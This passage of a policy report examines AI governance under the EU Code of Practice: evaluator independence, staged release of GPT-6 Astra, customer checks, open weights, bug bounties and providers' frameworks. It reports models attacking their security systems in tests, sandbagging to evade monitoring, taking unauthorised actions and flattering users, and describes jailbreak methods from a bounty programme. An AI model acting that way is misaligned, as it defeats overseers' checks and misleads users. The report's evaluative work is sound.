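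OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, says that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

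Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff are also restricted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. An employee who wants to report a concealed test result would have good reason to use the AI Office's whistleblower channel instead.

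Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. The lack of standards explains why the terms vary, but not why they fall short of what Altman promised two months earlier.

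### Are the embedded evaluators independent?

The Code's definition of independence rules out financial, operational and management dependence on the provider, as well as provider control over the evaluator's conclusions. Transluce does well on financial independence because it accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to need any one provider's fees to survive.

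Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work for OpenAI, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts somewhat in its favour. But a company that helps a provider improve its training would later be evaluating the results of its own advice, so OpenAI would be wise not to present Goodfire as one of its independent evaluators under Appendix 3.5.

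Operational dependence is harder to judge, because every embedded evaluator uses the provider's systems and could lose access overnight. A sensible test is whether the evaluator could continue its other work if the provider ended the arrangement. A strict reading of the Code would perversely rule out all embedded evaluators, even though they can see more than anyone else outside the company. OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff raises a similar question about management. Screening for security risks and conflicts of interest is reasonable, but OpenAI could use the same right to keep out a known critic.

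The restrictions on publication do not clearly breach the definition, which protects evaluators in "reaching conclusions and/or making recommendations" but doesn't mention publishing them. An evaluator whose contract forbade it to publish anything could still count as independent. The 30-business-day limit on delaying publication would not help much either, because it applies to evaluators who test models already on the market, while embedded evaluators often study internal ones. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them, which is reasonable for a security flaw but less so for a finding that the company ignored its own rules.

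*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR fails the stricter standard applied to financial auditors. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The point about authority is correct and applies to every voluntary arrangement. The social ties are a conflict of interest, but METR has contradicted Anthropic about the warning threshold, which is some evidence that the ties don't determine its conclusions.

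The AI Office plans to discuss many of these issues at its January 2027 workshop, including on what grounds a provider might redact or delay a report, whether reports should state how redactions affect their conclusions, who should grade evaluators, and whether evaluators need cooling-off periods and rotation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which the AI Office cites as an example for proposals, suggests building each evaluation around specific safety claims by the developer that evaluators can verify or falsify. This would partly meet Cotra's objection, because a claim such as "our monitoring covers every training run" can be checked even while the wider science is immature.

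### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Financial auditing shows how payment can compromise outside scrutiny. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from the energy company Enron for its audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. The United States then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, and set up a public body to inspect audits. Companies still pay their auditors, but the executives being audited have less control over who audits them.

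Safety auditing has had similar failures. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German certification firm, which PIP paid, approved its quality system. The firm announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. EU law now requires unannounced visits to makers of such devices. AI audits could fail in the same way if they check procedures without testing the product, or if evaluators see only what the provider has selected for them.

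The best evidence on auditor payment comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned some plants to a system in which auditors did not depend on the plant for work. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, independent staff repeated some of their measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. Auditors in this system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

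A pollution reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI model would resist human control. But the AI Office could copy parts of the design. Providers could pay into a common fund in proportion to the number of models they release. The AI Office could then assign evaluators who score highly for independence and qualifications, and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests. A provider could object to an evaluator because of a security risk or a conflict of interest, but would have to give the AI Office its reasons.

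A common fund would not remove evaluators' dependence on providers for access, which matters more than money for a nonprofit such as METR. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, and it can report little without access. Financial auditors have a legal right to see a company's books. The Code requires signatories to give their evaluators adequate access, but a signatory can usually choose a different evaluator for its next model. Appointing evaluators for fixed terms that cover several releases would reduce the pressure to soften their reports, because a provider could not replace an evaluator that criticized it before the next launch.

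## Staged release, customer checks and bug bounties

Before most users get access to a model, evaluators can test only some of the ways people will use it. Staged release means opening the model to successively larger groups of users, with a check before each step, so that the provider finds faults while it can still limit the damage. Gradual release without these checks isn't a governance measure, for example when a provider simply adds users as fast as its data centres can serve them.

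### GPT-6 Astra from training to general release

OpenAI published an unusual amount about its September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

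| Stage | Who had access | What OpenAI checked | What could stop the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Research staff | Isolation of the training systems, network controls, monitoring | A security failure, such as the Hugging Face intrusion |
| Internal use | Employees | Whether the model respects restrictions and stays within its task | A failed alignment evaluation |
| Release decision | Internal and outside testers | Cyber capabilities and resistance to misuse | Safeguards too weak for the "Critical" rating |
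| Limited release, 3 September | Selected organisations | Use of the model, through automated monitoring | No criterion in the launch announcements |
| Wider release, under way by 8 September | Paying ChatGPT customers and developers | The same monitoring | The monitor can stop individual tasks |

The early stages held the model back. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the intrusion, and did not restart a large training run for future versions until 28 August. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported that Anthropic also paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions.

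Before releasing Astra, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would target the surrounding security systems. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. A model that did this unprompted could pass a check it should fail, and every later stage of the release would then be based on a wrong result.

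OpenAI also tried known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with 20 different jailbreaks would have an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore adds filters outside the model and makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

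OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to organisations in its Daybreak programme for cybersecurity work, with paying customers and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). WBAP's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026) reported that the wider rollout had begun five days later.

A stage this short can reveal common faults but not rare ones. Suppose 500 early users run 40 tasks each, and a fault appears in one task out of 100,000. The early stage would have an 18% chance of revealing it, while ten million tasks after general release would produce about 100 cases. Vetted security professionals are the users least likely to misuse the model, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what criminals will try. An early stage is better at showing how often safeguards interrupt legitimate work.

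Commercial pressure discourages longer staged releases. Customers who had to wait for Astra complained, and Sam Altman apologised and promised broader access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

When OpenAI made Astra generally available, it kept the model's most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, with a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue to follow. This is tiered access rather than staged release, because most customers may never get those functions.

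### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei described several delays at Anthropic, which some headlines ran together:

- The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.
- It had limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
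- It would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable.
- It had put off pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, makes clear that Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described it as a delay to a model's release. The release pause has no end date and lasts until Anthropic itself judges that it has met a condition.

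As reported, the model doesn't have to pass any test before the 14-day wait ends. The wait is also short, about half the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most model evaluations. Amodei has proposed perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in August that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar, not imposing a fixed delay (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). A minimum wait is still useful if evaluators work during it, because managers then can't shorten the testing to meet a deadline.

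Pausing general release does little to reduce dangers inside the company. In August, Anthropic was using "Model 2" heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, with no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders could not misuse the model, but it could still have escaped a test environment or sabotaged code. Companies therefore need a separate check before they start using a model internally, which OpenAI's alignment evaluation is meant to provide.

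### Staged access in the Code

Measure 5.1 of the Code gives staged access as one example of a safety mitigation. In the text that Zacherl reproduces, a provider might limit access to vetted users, expand it gradually based on monitoring, or initially keep the weights private. These steps are optional. Soder and Prović (2025) note in *From Code to Compliance* that signatories must use state-of-the-art safety measures, but that the Code does not specify which ones.

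Staged release is optional as long as something else makes the risks acceptable, because a signatory may proceed only if it has found them acceptable. If a model's risks are acceptable with 500 vetted users but not with the public, the provider can restrict the model to those users or improve the safeguards, but it can't release the model to everyone as it is.

A limited release can also trigger a provider's duties before the public launch. Under the Act, a provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A closed preview for a dozen European companies would probably count. The provider would then have to give the AI Office a Model Report before the preview.

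### Use policies and customer checks

An acceptable use policy sets out what customers may and may not do with a model. The Act requires providers to include any such policy in their technical documentation. Under the Code's Copyright chapter, signatories must prohibit copyright-infringing uses in their policy or terms, while providers of open-source models need only alert users to the prohibition. The Safety and Security chapter mentions usage restrictions as one way to limit a risky model, and information about breaches as one thing a provider might monitor, but it doesn't require a policy against uses such as building weapons.

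Know-your-customer checks are meant to stop people from evading a policy by opening a new account after a ban. The term comes from banking, where laws against money laundering require banks to identify their customers. An AI provider might check a customer's identity, employer and intended use. The Code covers these checks only through its example of limiting access to vetted users.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, requires identity verification. The news site Parameter reported that OpenAI planned to expand access to one of its models from several hundred testers to thousands of verified security practitioners. In Europe, OpenAI has worked since May with EU and national cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026).

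Checking customers' identities does not show what they will do. An employee of a genuine security firm can still attack a competitor, and a criminal can steal a verified account. The experts in the 2024 survey had similar doubts about determined attackers. Identity checks are more useful after an attack, because the provider can match it to an account, permanently ban the person and give investigators a name, provided that someone reviews the usage records.

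The burden on legitimate users depends on how many people have to pass the check. Suppose the check wrongly rejects 2% of honest applicants. A provider would shut out 20,000 people if it checked all of its one million customers, but only 100 if it checked just the 5,000 who wanted advanced cyber functions. They would probably include many independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software, since they have no employer to vouch for them. A provider could let them appeal to a human reviewer and accept evidence such as a record of responsibly reported flaws.

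Automated safeguards can burden even customers who never apply for special access. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitoring could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but for developers using OpenAI's API, the task stops (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)). Customer checks could ease this burden if verified users were interrupted less often.

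Early access can also favour large firms. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was too good at finding software flaws. AllMind's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, a summary for investors, reported that about 50 organisations had access, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Apple. It also reported that 99% of the thousands of serious flaws the model had found were still unpatched. OpenAI offered its own cyber model more widely, to thousands of developers, according to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*.

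Starting with these companies makes sense for security because a flaw in a common operating system or browser affects hundreds of millions of people, and only the company that makes the product can fix it for all of them. But these companies also sell AI products and cloud services, and they gain experience with a new model before smaller rivals can buy it. Amazon and Google are also major investors in Anthropic.

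The security argument justifies early access for finding and fixing flaws, but not for building products. A provider could write that limit into its contracts, publish its selection criteria, set an end date for early access, and reserve places for small firms and volunteer projects whose software many others depend on. In this case the general public waited about two months. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has similar capabilities, on 9 June, and the related Mythos 5 lacks Fable's strict safeguards.

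### Updates, withdrawal and retirement

Decisions about a model continue after its general release. The US government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 within days of its launch. A provider may also have to change or withdraw a model because of what users report.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days after releasing it. The company had first tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. People often like flattery, so a test of whether users like a model can miss this fault. A staged release catches only the faults that the provider measures and is willing to act on.

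A provider may have reason to update its Model Report even when the model itself has not changed. Measure 7.6 of the Code gives the example of a material change in how the model is integrated into AI systems. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's published system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that works all day without supervision may create risks that a chatbot doesn't. The public appendix does not show whether OpenAI also updated its Model Report to the AI Office.

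If the risks are no longer acceptable, a signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The Code sets no maximum period of availability, although the 2024 stakeholder consultation included the idea.

Such a limit would keep customers from relying indefinitely on models with outdated safeguards. The jailbreak results for Sol and Astra show how much two models from one company can differ. An attacker who needs only moderate help may prefer the older, more compliant model. But a fixed expiry date would also remove harmless old models, and companies that have tested their products on one version would have to retest them. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

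A better rule would require a provider to repeat its current safety tests on every model it still offers, and to fix or retire any model that fails. The provider would give customers notice unless the danger was urgent. Retiring a model doesn't end the provider's security duties, because someone could still steal the weights. Under the Code, a signatory must protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them.

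### Models with published weights

Once a provider publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model, because anyone may have a copy. It also can't check who users are or force them to install updates. Users with some technical skill can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The provider therefore has to complete any release stages before it publishes the weights.

Before publishing a model's weights, the provider could offer the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and correct faults. It would then learn what people try to do with the model, but not what they could do after retraining it. To find that out, it has to retrain the model itself and test the result. OpenAI did this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed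 below its "High" risk level. OpenAI had postponed the release to run more safety tests, saying that published weights cannot be taken back.

Sharing a model's weights with a small group first still risks a public leak. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA models, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. A provider should therefore not share weights with a large group unless it would accept their publication.

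Supporters of open weights reply that openness lets outside researchers examine a model's inner workings without the provider's permission and repeat each other's experiments on a version that nobody has quietly changed. Openness also supports competition, because a small European company can run the model on its own computers, keep its customers' data there, and continue using it if the original provider raises prices or closes.

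These are strong reasons to publish most models but weaker reasons to skip the earlier stages, since keeping a model on the provider's servers for three months would only postpone the benefits. Scrutiny also helps less with dangerous capabilities than with ordinary faults. If researchers discover after publication that a model can help build a biological weapon, the finding may improve the next model, but nobody can correct the copies already downloaded.

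Delaying a release achieves less if others can build or download something similar. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in four sizes between February and November 2019, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. That August, two graduate students published their own version of the largest one. The stages should therefore be longest for models well ahead of those people can already obtain, since a model no more capable than these adds little danger. In 2024 the NTIA, a US agency, concluded that there was not enough evidence to restrict open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead, but models were far less capable then.

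The Code allows providers to publish models with systemic risk, but Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks such as retraining, given how the provider distributes the model. Few safeguards inside a model survive retraining by a skilled user, so a provider that wants to publish such a model will mostly have to show that the model lacks the dangerous capability, rather than that it refuses to use it.

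### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report faults. Unlike the external evaluators a provider commissions, participants choose whether and how to look, and most earn nothing. The provider publishes a scope, which lists the systems and kinds of fault it will pay for, and usually also publishes a scale of rewards.

Staff first triage each report by checking that it is in scope and hasn't been reported before, trying to reproduce the fault, and rating its severity. The team responsible then fixes the fault, the provider pays the finder, and the finder may be allowed to publish after an agreed period. A programme's success often depends on triage, because a company that takes months to answer soon loses its best participants.

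The process suits software vulnerabilities, such as a flaw that lets one customer read another's conversations. Such a flaw either exists or doesn't, and programmers can usually fix the code. Faults in a model's behaviour are harder to handle. A jailbreak may work only three times in ten. Changing a few words may produce what looks like a new jailbreak, so staff have to decide whether two reports describe the same fault. There is no single line of code to fix, and retraining the model against one trick may leave similar tricks working or make it refuse harmless requests.

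The severity of a jailbreak is also harder to judge than that of a software flaw. The software industry has a common scoring system, from 0 to 10, but AI companies have had nothing comparable for jailbreaks. OpenAI said in September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system. It also tests new models against the jailbreaks from earlier test periods to check that old faults haven't returned.

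In February 2025, Anthropic ran one of the best-documented bug bounties, to test whether new filters could stop a model from answering questions about chemical weapons. Participants had to get the model to answer eight such questions. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying, in more than 300,000 conversations. Four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any question. Successful methods included disguising text with codes and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones. Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 in rewards.

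In an earlier, private programme, 183 participants had spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype of the filters without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Together, the two programmes showed that the filters made attacks much harder but not impossible, and that a version people could use was easier to break.

The payments came to about $15 per hour of effort, which is very cheap for expert testing and means that most participants worked for interest or reputation. A criminal group might pay far more than a provider for a reliable jailbreak, so a bounty mainly attracts people who would rather report a fault than sell it.

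Participants in a bounty programme look for the faults that earn rewards. Anthropic's participants looked for answers about chemical weapons, not for discrimination or signs that the model might deceive its developer. A programme that rewards only universal jailbreaks also gives people little reason to report narrower ones. OpenAI's first security bounty, in 2023, excluded jailbreaks. A provider can reduce this problem by changing the topics regularly and offering a smaller reward for serious faults outside them, but it should never treat a lack of reports as evidence that the model is safe.

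A public bug bounty can also spread the methods it is meant to stop, as some surveyed experts feared. In its 2025 bounty on biological risks, OpenAI accepted participants by application and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement. These restrictions are reasonable for the worst dangers, but the public then depends on the company to report what participants found.

### Complaints, legal protection and affected communities

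Bug bounties and complaints procedures serve different people. Suppose a landlord screens tenants with software built on a general-purpose model, and the software wrongly rejects a woman because of her foreign surname. She needs a complaints procedure that leads to a correction. A researcher who shows that the model does this systematically might earn a bounty, if the provider pays for such findings. The researcher also needs the provider to promise not to sue them or close their account for running the tests. If the provider had consulted a tenants' association before releasing the model, the association could have warned it about surnames.

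| Measure | What the outsider gets | Position in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty for security flaws | Money | Expected for public-facing systems as appropriate, unless an alternative achieves the same aim |
| Bug bounty for model behaviour | Money | An example of monitoring after release |
| Complaints procedure | An answer and possibly a remedy | Required for copyright holders; for others, feedback and reporting channels are examples |
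| Legal protection for researchers | Freedom from lawsuits and account bans | Required for independent external evaluators who follow certain rules |
| Involvement of affected communities | Influence on what the provider tests and changes | Encouraged, with dialogue and consultation as examples |

Copyright holders have by far the strongest position. Signatories must name a contact point for them, accept electronic complaints, and handle these diligently and within a reasonable time. The rejected tenant has no equivalent right. She may have claims against the landlord under discrimination or data protection law, but the landlord can't repair the model. Extending the copyright procedure to people whom a model has harmed in other ways would take providers little extra work, since they already have to run it. The main difficulty is that a provider with hundreds of millions of users would receive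 many complaints about other companies' products. It could pass these on and look for patterns in the rest.

The Code's promise not to retaliate protects independent external evaluators, which most naturally means those the provider has given access under the same measure. A student who finds a serious fault through an ordinary account may have broken the use policy by looking for it, and can't be sure of the same protection. In a 2024 open letter, several hundred researchers and others asked AI companies for a broader promise. Providers could extend the Code's protection, on the same conditions, to anyone who tests in good faith. Attackers might then claim to be researchers when caught, but that would be hard to maintain if they had reported nothing to the provider.

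Community involvement is the easiest of these measures to fake, because a provider can hold a meeting and change nothing. The Code mentions frequent dialogue with affected stakeholders, lay interviews and community consultations as examples. A provider that took them seriously would consult before it settled its tests, pay participants for their time, and record which tests or safeguards it changed as a result. Communities often know which errors cause lasting harm in their own lives, and engineers may leave those errors out when they write the scope of a bounty. Communities can't be expected to know how a model might help someone attack a power grid.

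## Which measures providers have adopted

A company can promise a governance measure, write it into a policy and carry it out, and the measure may still prevent no harm. Take a rule that a risk committee must review every release. Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a provider has adopted it and whether it works:

- a signature on the Code, which shows that the provider intends to put someone in charge of overseeing systemic risk;
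- a published policy that sets up the committee and describes its powers;
- minutes, logs or an outside audit showing that the committee saw the test results before the last release;
- signs that the committee has made releases safer, such as a launch it delayed over a fault that turned out to be real.

Nearly all the public evidence of adoption consists of signatures and policies. Signatories send the AI Office unredacted Frameworks and Model Reports, but the Office does not appear to have published an assessment of any provider.

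### Signatures and refusals

The table follows the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
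| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, among others |

The list of signatories has shrunk since August 2025, when Euronews reported 26 initial signatories. There are now 21 full signatories. Several very small firms have dropped off, and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, joined later.

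Most of the signatories probably have no model that carries systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor indicator of it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider without such a model may still sign the Safety and Security chapter, and then specifies which of its models it will apply the measures to. Of the few providers to which the chapter applies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI have signed it, while Meta and the large Chinese developers have not.

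xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The company said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "an over-reach", as Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code* reports. For most of the measures discussed here, xAI has therefore made the same commitments as OpenAI. It has to show compliance with the duties on transparency and copyright in some other way.

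Meta refused the whole Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, added that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond the Act on testing, since it normally requires both internal and external testing, while the Act lets providers choose between them. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a provider that declines the Code still has to meet Article 55, but without an agreed description of what would be enough to comply.

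Meta refused to sign the Code, but it already had its own policy, the Frontier AI Framework, which it had published five months earlier, in February 2025.

By signing the GPAI Code of Practice, a provider states its intent to follow it. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls for a signature from someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, and states that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. The AI Office accepted at the outset that signatories might need time to implement some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, so for the first year a company could be a signatory in good standing without having implemented the whole Code.

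### What companies had already published

In *Mapping Industry Practices*, Lily Stelling and seven co-authors looked for precedents for each safety and security measure in the third draft. They gathered public documents from more than twelve companies, among them Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of these documents were model cards or safety frameworks. They then recorded the passages that seemed relevant to each measure.

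Most measures had precedents from at least five companies, which is a modest threshold. If the sample had 13 companies, five would be only 38% of them, so a measure could meet the threshold even if most companies lacked it. The matching is also deliberately loose, since a passage only has to be relevant to a measure. For example, "we consult outside experts where appropriate" is relevant to a measure on external assessors, but it doesn't commit the company to consulting anyone.

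For most measures in the Code, several companies had already written down something similar. This counters the objection that the Code's drafters invented requirements foreign to the industry. The Code may still require something new of individual companies, because a company with a precedent for one measure may not have one for another.

The University of Oxford published the comparison on 11 July 2025, one day after the final Code came out. The final Code had ten commitments instead of sixteen, and six subjects no longer had separate commitments.

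| Separate commitment in the third draft | Place in the final Code |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment across the model's lifecycle | Part of implementing the Framework |
| Adequacy assessments | The yearly Framework assessment |
| Independent external assessors | Measure 3.5 and the appendix on model evaluations |
| Protection against retaliation | An example of a healthy risk culture |
| Notifications to the AI Office | Spread across several commitments |
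| Public transparency | Measure 10.2, where necessary |

Four of the six changes mainly rearrange the draft's content. The other two weakened public transparency and protection against retaliation, so a company document that matched the draft on these measures may now go beyond what the Code requires.

Whistleblowing also had the fewest public precedents. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades leading developers, found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Other companies may well have had internal policies, but an engineer deciding whether to join a company, or a contractor who has noticed a problem, can't rely on a policy they haven't seen.

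### How assessors have scored the frameworks

The research organisation SaferAI took a stricter approach in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

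SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 52% if it matched the best existing practice among the twelve companies on every criterion. Even combined, the companies' best practices therefore met only about half of what the assessors wanted. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or stated the level of capability at which it would stop developing a model.

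The mapping and the scores are compatible. The mapping sounds encouraging and the scores damning because Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies had written anything on a subject, while SaferAI judged whether they had written enough. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, also co-authored the mapping.

A low score is limited evidence, because a company may do things its framework leaves out and can raise its score just by improving the writing. The criteria also assume that methods from nuclear power or aviation suit AI, which is disputable where nobody has the data to set a numerical risk limit. The missing stopping points are harder to excuse, because a company doesn't need accident statistics to name a test result at which it would stop.

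The AI Safety Index covers conduct as well as documents, and its governance section includes areas such as company structure and whistleblowing. No company received an overall grade above C+ in either of its 2025 editions. A newer edition came out in the summer of 2026, but according to the references in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), it uses evidence collected only up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face intrusion and two months before the Commission could enforce anything. The same paper warns that aggregate scores "can invite overinterpretation", a risk that applies to a single letter grade for a company's governance.

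None of these assessments measures compliance with the final Code. Outsiders could not measure it properly without the unredacted documents, which are in Brussels.

### Three frameworks compared

Companies outside the United States have also published frameworks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites those of NAVER in South Korea and G42 in Abu Dhabi. The table compares G42's February 2025 framework with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. G42 has not signed the Code, so it serves as a comparison from outside the European system.

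| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named risk owner | A Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate decides, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | A Chief Responsible AI Officer, with three colleagues |
| Board-level oversight | The board, alongside a trust that elects some of its directors | The board's Safety and Security Committee | A "Frontier AI Governance Board" made up of executives |
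| Outside evaluation | Outside reviews of its risk reports, and an embedded team from METR | Outside testers, and four embedded assessors | A yearly outside review of the framework |
| Incident process | Prepared procedures, for instance for stolen weights or a severe jailbreak | Covered in its Frontier Governance Framework | A response plan that includes sharing information with governments |
| Whistleblower policy | Anonymous reports of non-compliance | A published policy on raising concerns | Anonymous reports of non-compliance |

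All three companies have something to show for each item, but a checklist can establish little more than that, and their measures differ in detail. G42's governance board, for example, consists of four managers: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Under Measure 8.1 of the Code, they could support and monitor the people who own the risks, but they would not count as a committee of the supervisory board, even though their group is called a board.

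At OpenAI, the same person can be responsible for the company's revenue and for the final decision on whether a model is safe enough. The Safety and Security Committee limits this problem because it can oversee the decision from outside management. Anthropic's officer has a clearer title but is an executive who needs the chief executive's agreement. That officer could therefore end up in the same position as the risk officer with the Thursday launch.

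The rows on incidents and whistleblowers are the least informative. A company with a procedure for stolen weights might still not report a near miss to a regulator. An anonymous channel is much less useful if reports go to the officer who approved the release than if they go to the board.

OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company's safety and security practices align with emerging legal requirements, including the Code. The company also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023. Having two documents is sensible if both lead to the same decisions. If they differ, for example because only one covers a particular risk, staff need to know which applies, and under the Code OpenAI would have to follow the version it sent to the AI Office.

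Voluntary policies can also become weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its scaling policy, replacing a commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind with public goals and regular risk reports. The reports gave outsiders more to examine, but the policy lost the commitment that had made it distinctive. Comparing only the number of governance measures before and after the revision would probably have shown an improvement.

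Both American companies had frameworks before the Code's first draft, so the Code does not explain every measure in the table. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has also required large frontier developers to publish a framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and give employees an anonymous internal channel for concerns. A company that set up such a channel in 2026 may have done so to comply with SB 53, even if it also reported the channel to the EU.

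### Whether companies follow their policies

Public evidence of what providers do comes mostly from known lapses. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It released the final version in August, about three months late and after it had launched its Grok 4 model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card, and explained that the release was experimental. That explanation would not help a signatory of the Code much, because even an experimental release can place a model on the market.

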